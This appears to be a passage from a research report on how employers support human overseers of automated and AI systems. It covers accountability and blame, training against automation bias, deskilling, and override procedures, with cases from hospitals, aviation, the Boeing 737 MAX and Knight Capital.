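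A targeted bonus also has a drawback, because it pays people to check only where the AI is unsure. In the targeted group, people accepted the AI's answer for 10.1% of the images that carried a bonus and 45.2% of those that didn't. The software in Ruth's hospital could have been entirely confident in its dose, since it did the arithmetic correctly on a wrong weight, in which case a bonus tied to low confidence would have given her no reason to open the chart.

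### Why blame lands on the overseer

Accountability can improve judgment only if the people asking for explanations can tell what the overseer could have done. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that they often can't. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the overseer of a complex system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

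One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems but wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. The blockage that started the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

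Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that leave out the designers, managers and regulators who decided what the operators could see. Her argument depends on a few famous accidents, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

Survey experiments suggest that blaming the human is at least a common reaction. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary cases in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver more than the car when both had made mistakes. *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*, an IO+ news article about a TU Delft study, reports that participants blamed the driver most even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the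 crash.

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compared what observers believe about a person's contribution with a measure of the contribution itself. The measure is

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's action, Y is the machine's output and H stands for uncertainty. H(X) is how hard it is to predict the action, and H(X|Y) is how hard it remains once you know what the machine recommended. If the person always does what the machine recommends, no uncertainty remains and their responsibility is zero. If the machine's output tells you nothing about what they will do, it is 100%. This is responsibility in a narrow causal sense, and it is no measure of merit. Someone who ignores an excellent machine and flips a coin scores 100%.

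In each of thirty pairs of engineering students, one student sorted factory items into intact and defective, using the height of a rectangle on a screen and an automated alert, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair used two alert systems, one about as good as an unaided person and one much better. Afterwards both students rated how much the sorter had contributed.

| | Less accurate alerts | Accurate alerts |
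|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility if they use the alerts as well as possible | 69% | 12% |
| User's actual responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| User's rating of their own responsibility, out of 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observer's rating of the user's responsibility, out of 7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers made too little allowance for the quality of the machine. When it improved, their ratings of the users' responsibility fell by 1.1 points, while the users' own ratings fell by 2.0. Observers did not rate the users' responsibility consistently higher. Their ratings were also partly justified, because users with the accurate alerts contributed more than they should have. These users distrusted the alerts and overruled them too often.

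### Blamed for obeying and blamed for checking

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied an alert at a cheese factory in Israel that appears when one of 30 milk tanks is empty. The operator responds by pressing a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and the alert appears for a tank that still holds milk. Flushing that tank costs an average of 5,040 shekels. An operator who suspects a false alert can climb the tank and look inside, but this takes 15 minutes, and if the tank is empty the delay costs 750 shekels.

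Each tank empties 4.8 times a day, so over a month of 27 working days the operators see nearly 3,900 alerts, of which one is false. Operators estimate that their memory of whether a tank is empty is right nine times out of ten. Even when an operator believes the tank is full, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. In that case, flushing costs about 11 shekels on average in ruined milk, compared with about 748 for a needless climb. The operator should flush every time, and his responsibility on Douer and Meyer's measure is zero.

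The researchers described three incidents to five people at the factory. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought obeying the alert was mostly correct. The shift supervisor held the operator in the incident fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. In another incident, the operator doubted a correct alert and climbed up to check. Most of the five approved of the check, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held him responsible for the delay.

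Douer and colleagues acknowledge that the five answers are anecdotal. The managers also had a point about the first incident. The supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts four hours, so a phone call would have saved the milk. The calculation leaves out this option. But calling before every flush would pay for itself only if each call cost less than about 1.3 shekels, because only one call in nearly 3,900 would prevent a mistake. Managers who look back at a single ruined tank overlook the thousands of calls that would have been unnecessary.

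Overseers don't always accept the responsibility that other people assign them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system ruled out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six options. People with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the option the AI left them was always right.

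An overseer who can only approve is likely to feel that she isn't responsible for the outcome, and reminding her that she is accountable won't give her a choice. Feeling less responsible may also make people less careful. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people AI advice on a price classification task, with explanations for some of them. The explanations directly reduced the number of correct answers that people gave up for wrong advice. But they also led people to place more responsibility on the AI, which was associated with giving up more correct answers. The experiment varied only the explanations, so it can't establish that the shift in responsibility caused those mistakes.

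### Protection from blame

In a just culture, managers punish recklessness but not honest mistakes or interventions made in good faith. This fits well with accountability for process. A hospital can ask a pharmacist how she decided to stop a dose without punishing her if the dose turns out to have been right. If she noticed that the patient's recorded weight looked odd and checked it, she can justify her decision whether or not the dose was right.

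Somebody still has to decide which mistakes were honest, usually after learning how things turned out. Knowing the outcome can distort that decision, as the remaining incident at the cheese factory suggests. The operator again obeyed a false alert, but this time the supervisor and both managers held him only partly responsible. The alert was more believable because the tank had been filled hours earlier, which is a fair reason for leniency. But they also considered the size of the loss, 2,000 shekels, which he couldn't have known. An employer can reduce this effect by writing down in advance which checks it expects, and by having someone judge the decision before learning the result.

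Confidential incident reporting, long established in aviation, lets staff describe mistakes and near misses without their managers learning who they are. Its main attraction for the oversight of automation is that it could reveal errors that leave no other trace, such as when an overseer accepts a wrong output and notices the mistake an hour later. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A department with many reports may make more errors than others, or its staff may be less afraid to mention them, so a manager who sets a target for fewer reports is likely to discourage staff from reporting. Reports also need checking against the system's logs, because the pilots in the simulator study tended to "remember" warning signs that they had expected to see but that had never appeared.

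Other protections apply at the moment a worker intervenes. In car factories that follow Toyota's methods, an assembly worker who notices a fault can pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. Employers in hazardous industries such as oil and construction often grant "stop-work authority", which lets any worker halt a job that looks dangerous. The worker doesn't have to prove anything first, because the job is stopped so that someone can check it properly. Ruth could only accept or overrule the dose. Since she only suspected a problem, a button that held the order until someone had opened the chart would have suited her better.

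The right to stop only partly carries over to automation. An assembly worker can see a crooked door, but an overseer often sees only the machine's output, and permission to act doesn't help someone who doesn't suspect a problem. At the cheese factory, production workers usually discover a false alert about five minutes after the flush, when they see the cheese line producing something green, which the control room can't see. A deployer might therefore gain more from extending the right to stop to people further along the process, such as the nurse who gives the dose, than from reminding the overseer of it.

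Stopping also has to be safe. Halting a warehouse robot usually is, but the operators at Three Mile Island caused damage by switching equipment off. Local managers also have to respect the right to intervene, and in some Polish job centres they did not.

None of the experiments on accountability or bonuses tested whether overseers who were promised protection from blame caught more of the machine's errors than those who were not. An employer with several teams could test this by making the promise to some teams first and planting the same known errors in every team's work.

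## Does training prepare people for the failures they must catch?

A promise not to punish mistaken overrides helps only overseers who suspect that something is wrong. Training is the employer's main way to help them recognise when to be suspicious. Ruth's hospital could have warned her that the dosing software makes mistakes, had her practise on orders in which the software had used a wrong weight, or kept her in practice at calculating children's doses herself, so that a doubled dose would have looked plainly wrong. The evidence that warnings help is weak, the evidence for practice with failures is better, and the evidence on how quickly unused skills fade is mixed.

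### Telling people that the system can be wrong

Warning people takes almost no effort. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning led people to check more, though an overseer who checks more can still miss the error.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave eight maths puzzles to 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Each puzzle came with an answer from the version of ChatGPT current in October 2024, and half the answers were wrong. Nineteen students first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. This text took about four minutes to read. The other 17 students read only a general introduction.

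Students who had read it accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance.

The experiment had too few students to show that the lesson was useless. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points in accepted wrong answers to a rise of about 13. The rejected right answers are more worrying. A general warning casts doubt on every output, but an overseer needs to distinguish the wrong outputs from the right ones. A text about chatbots in general is unlikely to help a student find which of eight solutions contains a mistake.

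Students who rejected a wrong answer also usually failed to find the right one. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong answers and then picked the correct option, out of four, only 22 times, compared with about 17 expected from guessing.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that made people less likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. They also cite a study in which Chiang and Yin briefly warned people that a system performs worse on unfamiliar data, which reduced reliance on its mistakes. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a chatbot in a science task. But when the psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau urged people to distrust an AI system whose advice on classifying shapes was getting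 worse, performance did not improve and tended to decline, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from their research centre, TRR 318.

Chiang and Yin's warning may have worked partly because it specified when to be suspicious, but Morrill and Noetel's text also worked, and it was general. Some trials measure outcomes less closely related to oversight. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested an animation and a set of images on 592 Australian adults. Their main measure was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT health questions, but a person with sensible intentions can still fail to recognise a bad answer.

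### Meeting the failures in practice

The best evidence on practising with failures comes from experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Participants, mostly engineering students, supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the cause. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each click took time, and they had two other tasks.

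In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, a diagnostic aid could miss a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or name the wrong cause, which can lead to a commission error. All 24 participants were told that the aid might fail, and some also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. They watched the system no more closely between alarms than the others did.

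Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tried the opposite in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They told all the trainees that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of those who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When it missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warning-only group had apparently learned more from one real miss than from the warning.

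The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault of the test, and about three-quarters of the participants followed it, in almost equal numbers from the two groups. Trainees who had learned that the alarm could fail to sound did not become more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. They seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate systems. With about a dozen people in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the two experiments mirror each other.

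*Misuse of automation*, a larger study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, tested 88 students who had all practised diagnosing faults by hand for hours and been told always to cross-check the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session, and gave all of them one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not received the earlier wrong diagnosis followed the final one, compared with two of the 44 who had.

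One bad experience brought a large benefit, but the benefit may not last. Among students who had seen only five correct diagnoses before the final failure, six without the earlier bad experience followed the wrong advice, and none with it did. Among those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses, three without the experience and two with it followed the wrong advice. These groups are too small to prove that the effect fades, but employers should not assume that brief exposure to failures will protect an overseer for long.

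Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it, but four of these five seem to have clicked through the readings without taking them in. An audit that counted clicks would have rated them as careful. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They cannot eliminate it, but the Berlin experiments suggest that experience of the right kind of failure can reduce it considerably.

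In a hospital, then, practice on wrong doses may not help a pharmacist notice that the software has failed to flag a dangerous combination of drugs. The course would have to include both kinds of failure. Trainees also need to be free to make mistakes. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Tara Behrend described an AI-based course for surgeons in which students feared that the system would record their errors. They performed unnaturally, and the training suffered. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, said at the same event that she lets students use language models for homework but marks them down for false citations. This applies the Berlin method to AI tools, though she said only that she hoped it worked and reported no measurements.

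### Keeping the skill to take over

After recognising a failure, an overseer may also have to do the work by hand. Bainbridge argued that monitoring erodes the skills needed to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found that some of these skills last much better than others.

In one study, 16 airline pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours flew a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation removed. Only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells a pilot how to steer. Even so, the pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. When they flew by hand using only the basic instruments, they strayed off course on only one of 48 arrival segments.

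Navigation went much worse. The pilots normally used a computer that stores the whole route and moves from one leg to the next. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Most still remembered how to tune the radios, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

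The experimenters also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors. Pilots who follow the computer's work may be rehearsing the skill while it flies, although less able pilots may simply be worse at concentrating. The study also tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. The copilot did routine tasks on request but, unlike a copilot on a real flight, was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions. Still, the study suggests that practising only the physical part of a job would miss the part most at risk. If Ruth rehearsed only which buttons to press, she wouldn't be practising how to work out doses from a child's weight and age.

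Pilots have had decades to get out of practice, but a newer question is whether AI tools erode skill within months. Most of the debate has been about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

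The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working unaided, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The main objection is that the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software or do without it, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues list this increase as a limitation and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall remained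 after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier, although in a randomised trial the same software had raised detection by about a fifth. The doctors' skill may have fallen so far that the software only partly made up for it. But lower detection both with and without the software would also be expected if the new patients had fewer adenomas.

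*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, planned in advance, in which thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The main measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | Norway, experienced doctors (polyps) | Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps) |
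|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level, adjusting for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original odds (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times (0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish study. The Norwegian result is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but both studies are consistent with a modest loss.

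The Norwegian study also had no comparison group that never used AI, and doctors could have regained lost skill during the months-long final phase. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats a further set of colonoscopy data as reassuring. The Polish study is a reason for clinics to measure doctors' performance without AI regularly, but it doesn't establish that AI made the doctors worse.

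People may also never develop the skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged misinformation more accurately while talking to a chatbot, but their accuracy when they later judged items alone declined over four weeks. Part of the decline appeared within single sessions, so tiredness may have contributed, but a month of using the chatbot did not teach people to judge better without it.

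### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people and showed the danger of a company relying on people to catch a failure it has not described to them.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air with one of two sensors. If that sensor gave a falsely steep reading, the software pushed the nose down during normal flight. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

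Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. In 2016 its chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. By then, Boeing had extended MCAS to work at low speeds, such as those in the minutes after take-off. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about this change.

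Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the differences between the MAX and earlier 737s small. If the FAA considered the aircraft similar enough, airlines could move their 737 pilots to the MAX with a short computer course instead of simulator sessions, which cost money and take pilots off the schedule. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. A full description of MCAS in the manual would have made that requirement more likely.

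Boeing's safety case assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already knew, and switch off the motor that moves the tail. It also assumed that they would react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board also found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered the tail movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. The test pilots therefore faced only the tail movement, while a real crew would also face alerts about airspeed and altitude and a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. MCAS also moved the stabiliser in bursts, whereas the runaway stabiliser pilots knew moved continuously.

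On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times without identifying the cause, then handed over to the first officer, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The day before, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the tail motor and landed safely. So pilots without special training could survive the failure, but Boeing's assumption required nearly every crew to do so.

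Boeing and the FAA responded by reminding pilots of the runaway-stabiliser checklist, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back by hand. They restored power to the motor, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed. A simulator session that reproduced the forces could have shown them how hard the wheel would be to turn at that speed, which reading a bulletin had not.

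Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide that month. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors, act only once per event, and never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. Every MAX pilot also had to complete simulator training that covered a false sensor reading, a runaway stabiliser and moving the stabiliser by hand. Because the software and the training changed together, the aircraft's later record can't show how much the training contributed.

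### Failures nobody has foreseen

Boeing knew about MCAS and could have trained pilots for it. In other cases, training covers a failure but not the conditions in which it occurs. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never regained control. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the crew had no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. The airline had covered unreliable speed readings only at lower altitudes.

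Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots a similar problem in the simulator by blocking the system that feeds every airspeed display. All the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false reading until the stick shaker went off. Half set it off four times or more. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

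Varied practice can prepare people for new combinations of failures they have practised, but it may not help with unrelated ones. In a simulator experiment in the Netherlands, ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a changing order and without knowing what was coming, while ten others repeated the same failures with full warning. In a later surprise test that combined a failing engine with a weakening rudder, the first group understood the problem better and flew better. The groups did not differ significantly when the surprise was a false airspeed reading, which neither had practised.

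An instructor can't rehearse a failure that nobody has thought of. Tests that plant known errors in daily work have the same limit. Employers can still teach people to routinely compare the machine's output with something independent of it, which they can do without knowing what has gone wrong. This doesn't always prevent mistakes. In another of Casner's tests, one altimeter gave a false reading while the others worked. All five pilots who didn't look at the others strayed from their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did look.

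Comparing two sources also fails when both depend on the same mistake. Ruth's best check was the child's chart. If the hospital had also copied the clerk's figure into the chart, she could have found that it agreed with the software and accepted the dose with more confidence than before.

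## What do override procedures allow, and how much effort do they cost?

An overseer who has learned to recognise a wrong output also needs permission and a practical way to change it. Some employers let the software's output stand whatever the overseer thinks, others let anyone on shift switch the system off, and most arrangements fall somewhere in between.

### Five kinds of procedure

The table runs from the least permissive procedure to the most permissive.

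| Procedure | What it protects against | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| No power to change the output | Careless, tired or dishonest staff undoing a correct output | Looking for errors at all, since the overseer can do nothing about them |
| Override with a second person's approval | One person's mistake or fraud | Overriding when the approver is busy, senior or hard to reach |
| Override with a written reason | Thoughtless overrides, and losing track of where the machine goes wrong | Acting on a suspicion that is hard to put into words |
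| Free override of one output | Delay | Stopping to check before overriding |
| Authority to stop the whole system | A fault that produces errors faster than anyone can correct them | Acting early, because stopping also halts the correct outputs |

Having to give a written reason for an override takes an overseer time but leaves the decision with her. Needing approval is more restrictive because the approver can refuse. At naviHealth, physicians refused most of the longer stays that case managers requested. If an approver agrees only half the time, an overseer has to make an average of two requests for every output she changes. Ruth's hospital required both a justification and a call to the duty doctor.

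Giving people more power to override a system isn't always better. Banks set some limits that no trader can override, because traders sometimes mistype orders. Employers can also combine procedures. For example, a factory worker may have no say over how a robot moves but still be able to press its emergency stop.

### When overriding means typing the right answer

Even a small extra step can change what overseers do. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

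Each person saw ten tables and judged whether the AI's figure for each was correct. The researchers varied three things at random, which made eight groups. Half the participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI would last. Half the participants could earn a 75p bonus on top of their £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

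Participants who had to type the right figure made fewer corrections. They let more errors through, but they also changed fewer figures that were already correct. Overall they judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% in the other half, or about one fewer mistake for every seven people. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, these participants still made fewer corrections, but accuracy no longer differed between the two halves.

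Beck and colleagues (2026) mention the missed errors in the abstract of the journal version, but not the needless changes that participants avoided. An employer has to consider both. If missing an overdose does far more harm than querying a correct dose, a pharmacy could make fewer mistakes in total and still become more dangerous.

Typing a correction takes little effort, but participants have to know the right answer. A participant who thought a figure looked odd but couldn't find the right one may have accepted it. Another may have looked for the right figure and found that the AI had already given it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a wish to save work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag suspicious outputs and another correct them when missed errors are the main worry. They didn't test this, and it would take a second person's time, but it would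 let people report a doubt without having to resolve it.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had a consistent effect. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or participants may already have been trying their best. The types of error they missed support the last explanation. They caught 82% of errors that looked like misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or row, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules, which a bonus can't provide.

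Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those less favourable to AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making staff more sceptical would help.

The experiment probably understates the burden in a real job. Participants checked only ten figures, over half of the scored ones were wrong, and the extra step required only one number. An overseer late in a long shift, checking a machine that is nearly always right, has less reason to expect an error and may have to fill in a longer form.

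### Nurses and sepsis alerts

In hospitals, a nurse may need a doctor's approval to override an alert. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, described a case to the Wall Street Journal in 2023 in which an alert had flagged her patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, Beebe was sure the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. She understood that she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew his blood, which carried a risk of infection, and the test came back negative.

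UC Davis replied that its protocols recommend a blood test after an alert but do not require one. It said that a nurse who feels strongly that the test makes no sense should use her judgment and contact the physician, and that the hospital doesn't discipline nurses for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care".

Both accounts involve a physician, but the nurse needs permission in Beebe's and seems to have the authority already in the hospital's. A nurse can use that authority only if she knows she has it. A hospital could check this by asking nurses and managers separately to write down what a nurse may do when she disagrees with an alert. If their answers differ, the written policy isn't being followed in practice.

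One can argue for requiring a second opinion here, because sepsis can kill quickly and a blood test is a small harm by comparison. But the same kind of alert can lead to a dangerous treatment. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman with very low blood pressure who arrived at a Nevada emergency department a few years ago. After a sepsis alert, the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. He warned the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard them prescribed a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

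A sensible procedure would treat the two actions differently, for example by making the blood test the default and letting any nurse hold the fluids while a doctor looks at the patient. Hart got his second opinion only because a physician was within earshot. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

Rules can also make it laborious to dismiss a plainly false alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente said it tests its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

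Surveys by National Nurses United, a union, suggest that such restrictions are common. In one survey of 1,042 nurses, 24% had received a prompt from AI to make a choice they thought was against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. Those last three percentages describe only about 250 people, and the question covered staffing as well as care, so some of the decisions may not have been a bedside nurse's to make. In a later survey, reported by Healthcare Brew (2024), 40% of respondents said they couldn't override algorithms' predictions of patient outcomes, and 29% said they couldn't change computer-generated entries about wounds or pain in patients' records. The union campaigns on this issue, and nurses who had trouble with AI may have been more likely to respond.

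Nurses have since won some rights through their contracts. In February 2026, more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian ended a strike that had lasted over a month with a deal that included, for the first time, safeguards on AI, according to Fortune (2026). The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which attacked the deal as too weak, reports that the deal lets nurses use clinical judgment when they disagree with an AI recommendation, but doesn't stop the hospital replacing nurses with AI. In August, the New York State Nurses Association announced a contract at Brooklyn Methodist, another NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, with provisions to protect nurses' clinical judgment.

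Other contracts give nurses influence over which systems a hospital adopts. At Northwell's South Shore hospital, nurses won the right in 2025 to review AI before the hospital introduces it, according to Kane, the NYSNA's executive director. The University of California's contract, which took effect that November, involves nurses in selecting and designing new tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Nurses could use these rights to keep out a bad sepsis model or demand a better override button, but neither right helps a nurse like Beebe when an alert is wrong during a shift.

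The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a US Senate bill that has not become law, would go further. It would require employers to let health professionals override AI outputs promptly when they judge it appropriate for the patient, and to train them in when and how to do so. It would ban employers from punishing such overrides, including through worse shifts, poor reviews or retaliatory investigations. It would also cover staff who make coverage decisions for health insurers, so it could apply to case managers like those at naviHealth.

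The bill would also prohibit employers from sharing data on how often an identifiable professional overrides the system. Ruth's manager could no longer mention a colleague's five overrides at a team meeting, but hospitals would find it harder to discuss a professional who accepts every output without checking it. The bill would still let employers review how well the AI performs, and it says that staff feedback should cover outputs that need frequent overriding.

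### Knight Capital's missing stop procedure

The nurses' disputes concern one patient at a time, but at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, a single fault produced millions of wrong orders on the morning of 1 August 2012, and staff had no procedure for stopping them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

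Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the days before the accident, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades without retesting the old function, so the function kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

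From about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

When trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

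Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

If the loss had built up evenly, each minute of delay would have cost about $10 million. But disconnecting the router would have interrupted customers' orders. The router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and until the attempted repair most of its servers were processing the new orders correctly. A technician with no instructions had to choose between disconnecting it, for which he might be blamed, and searching a little longer for the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

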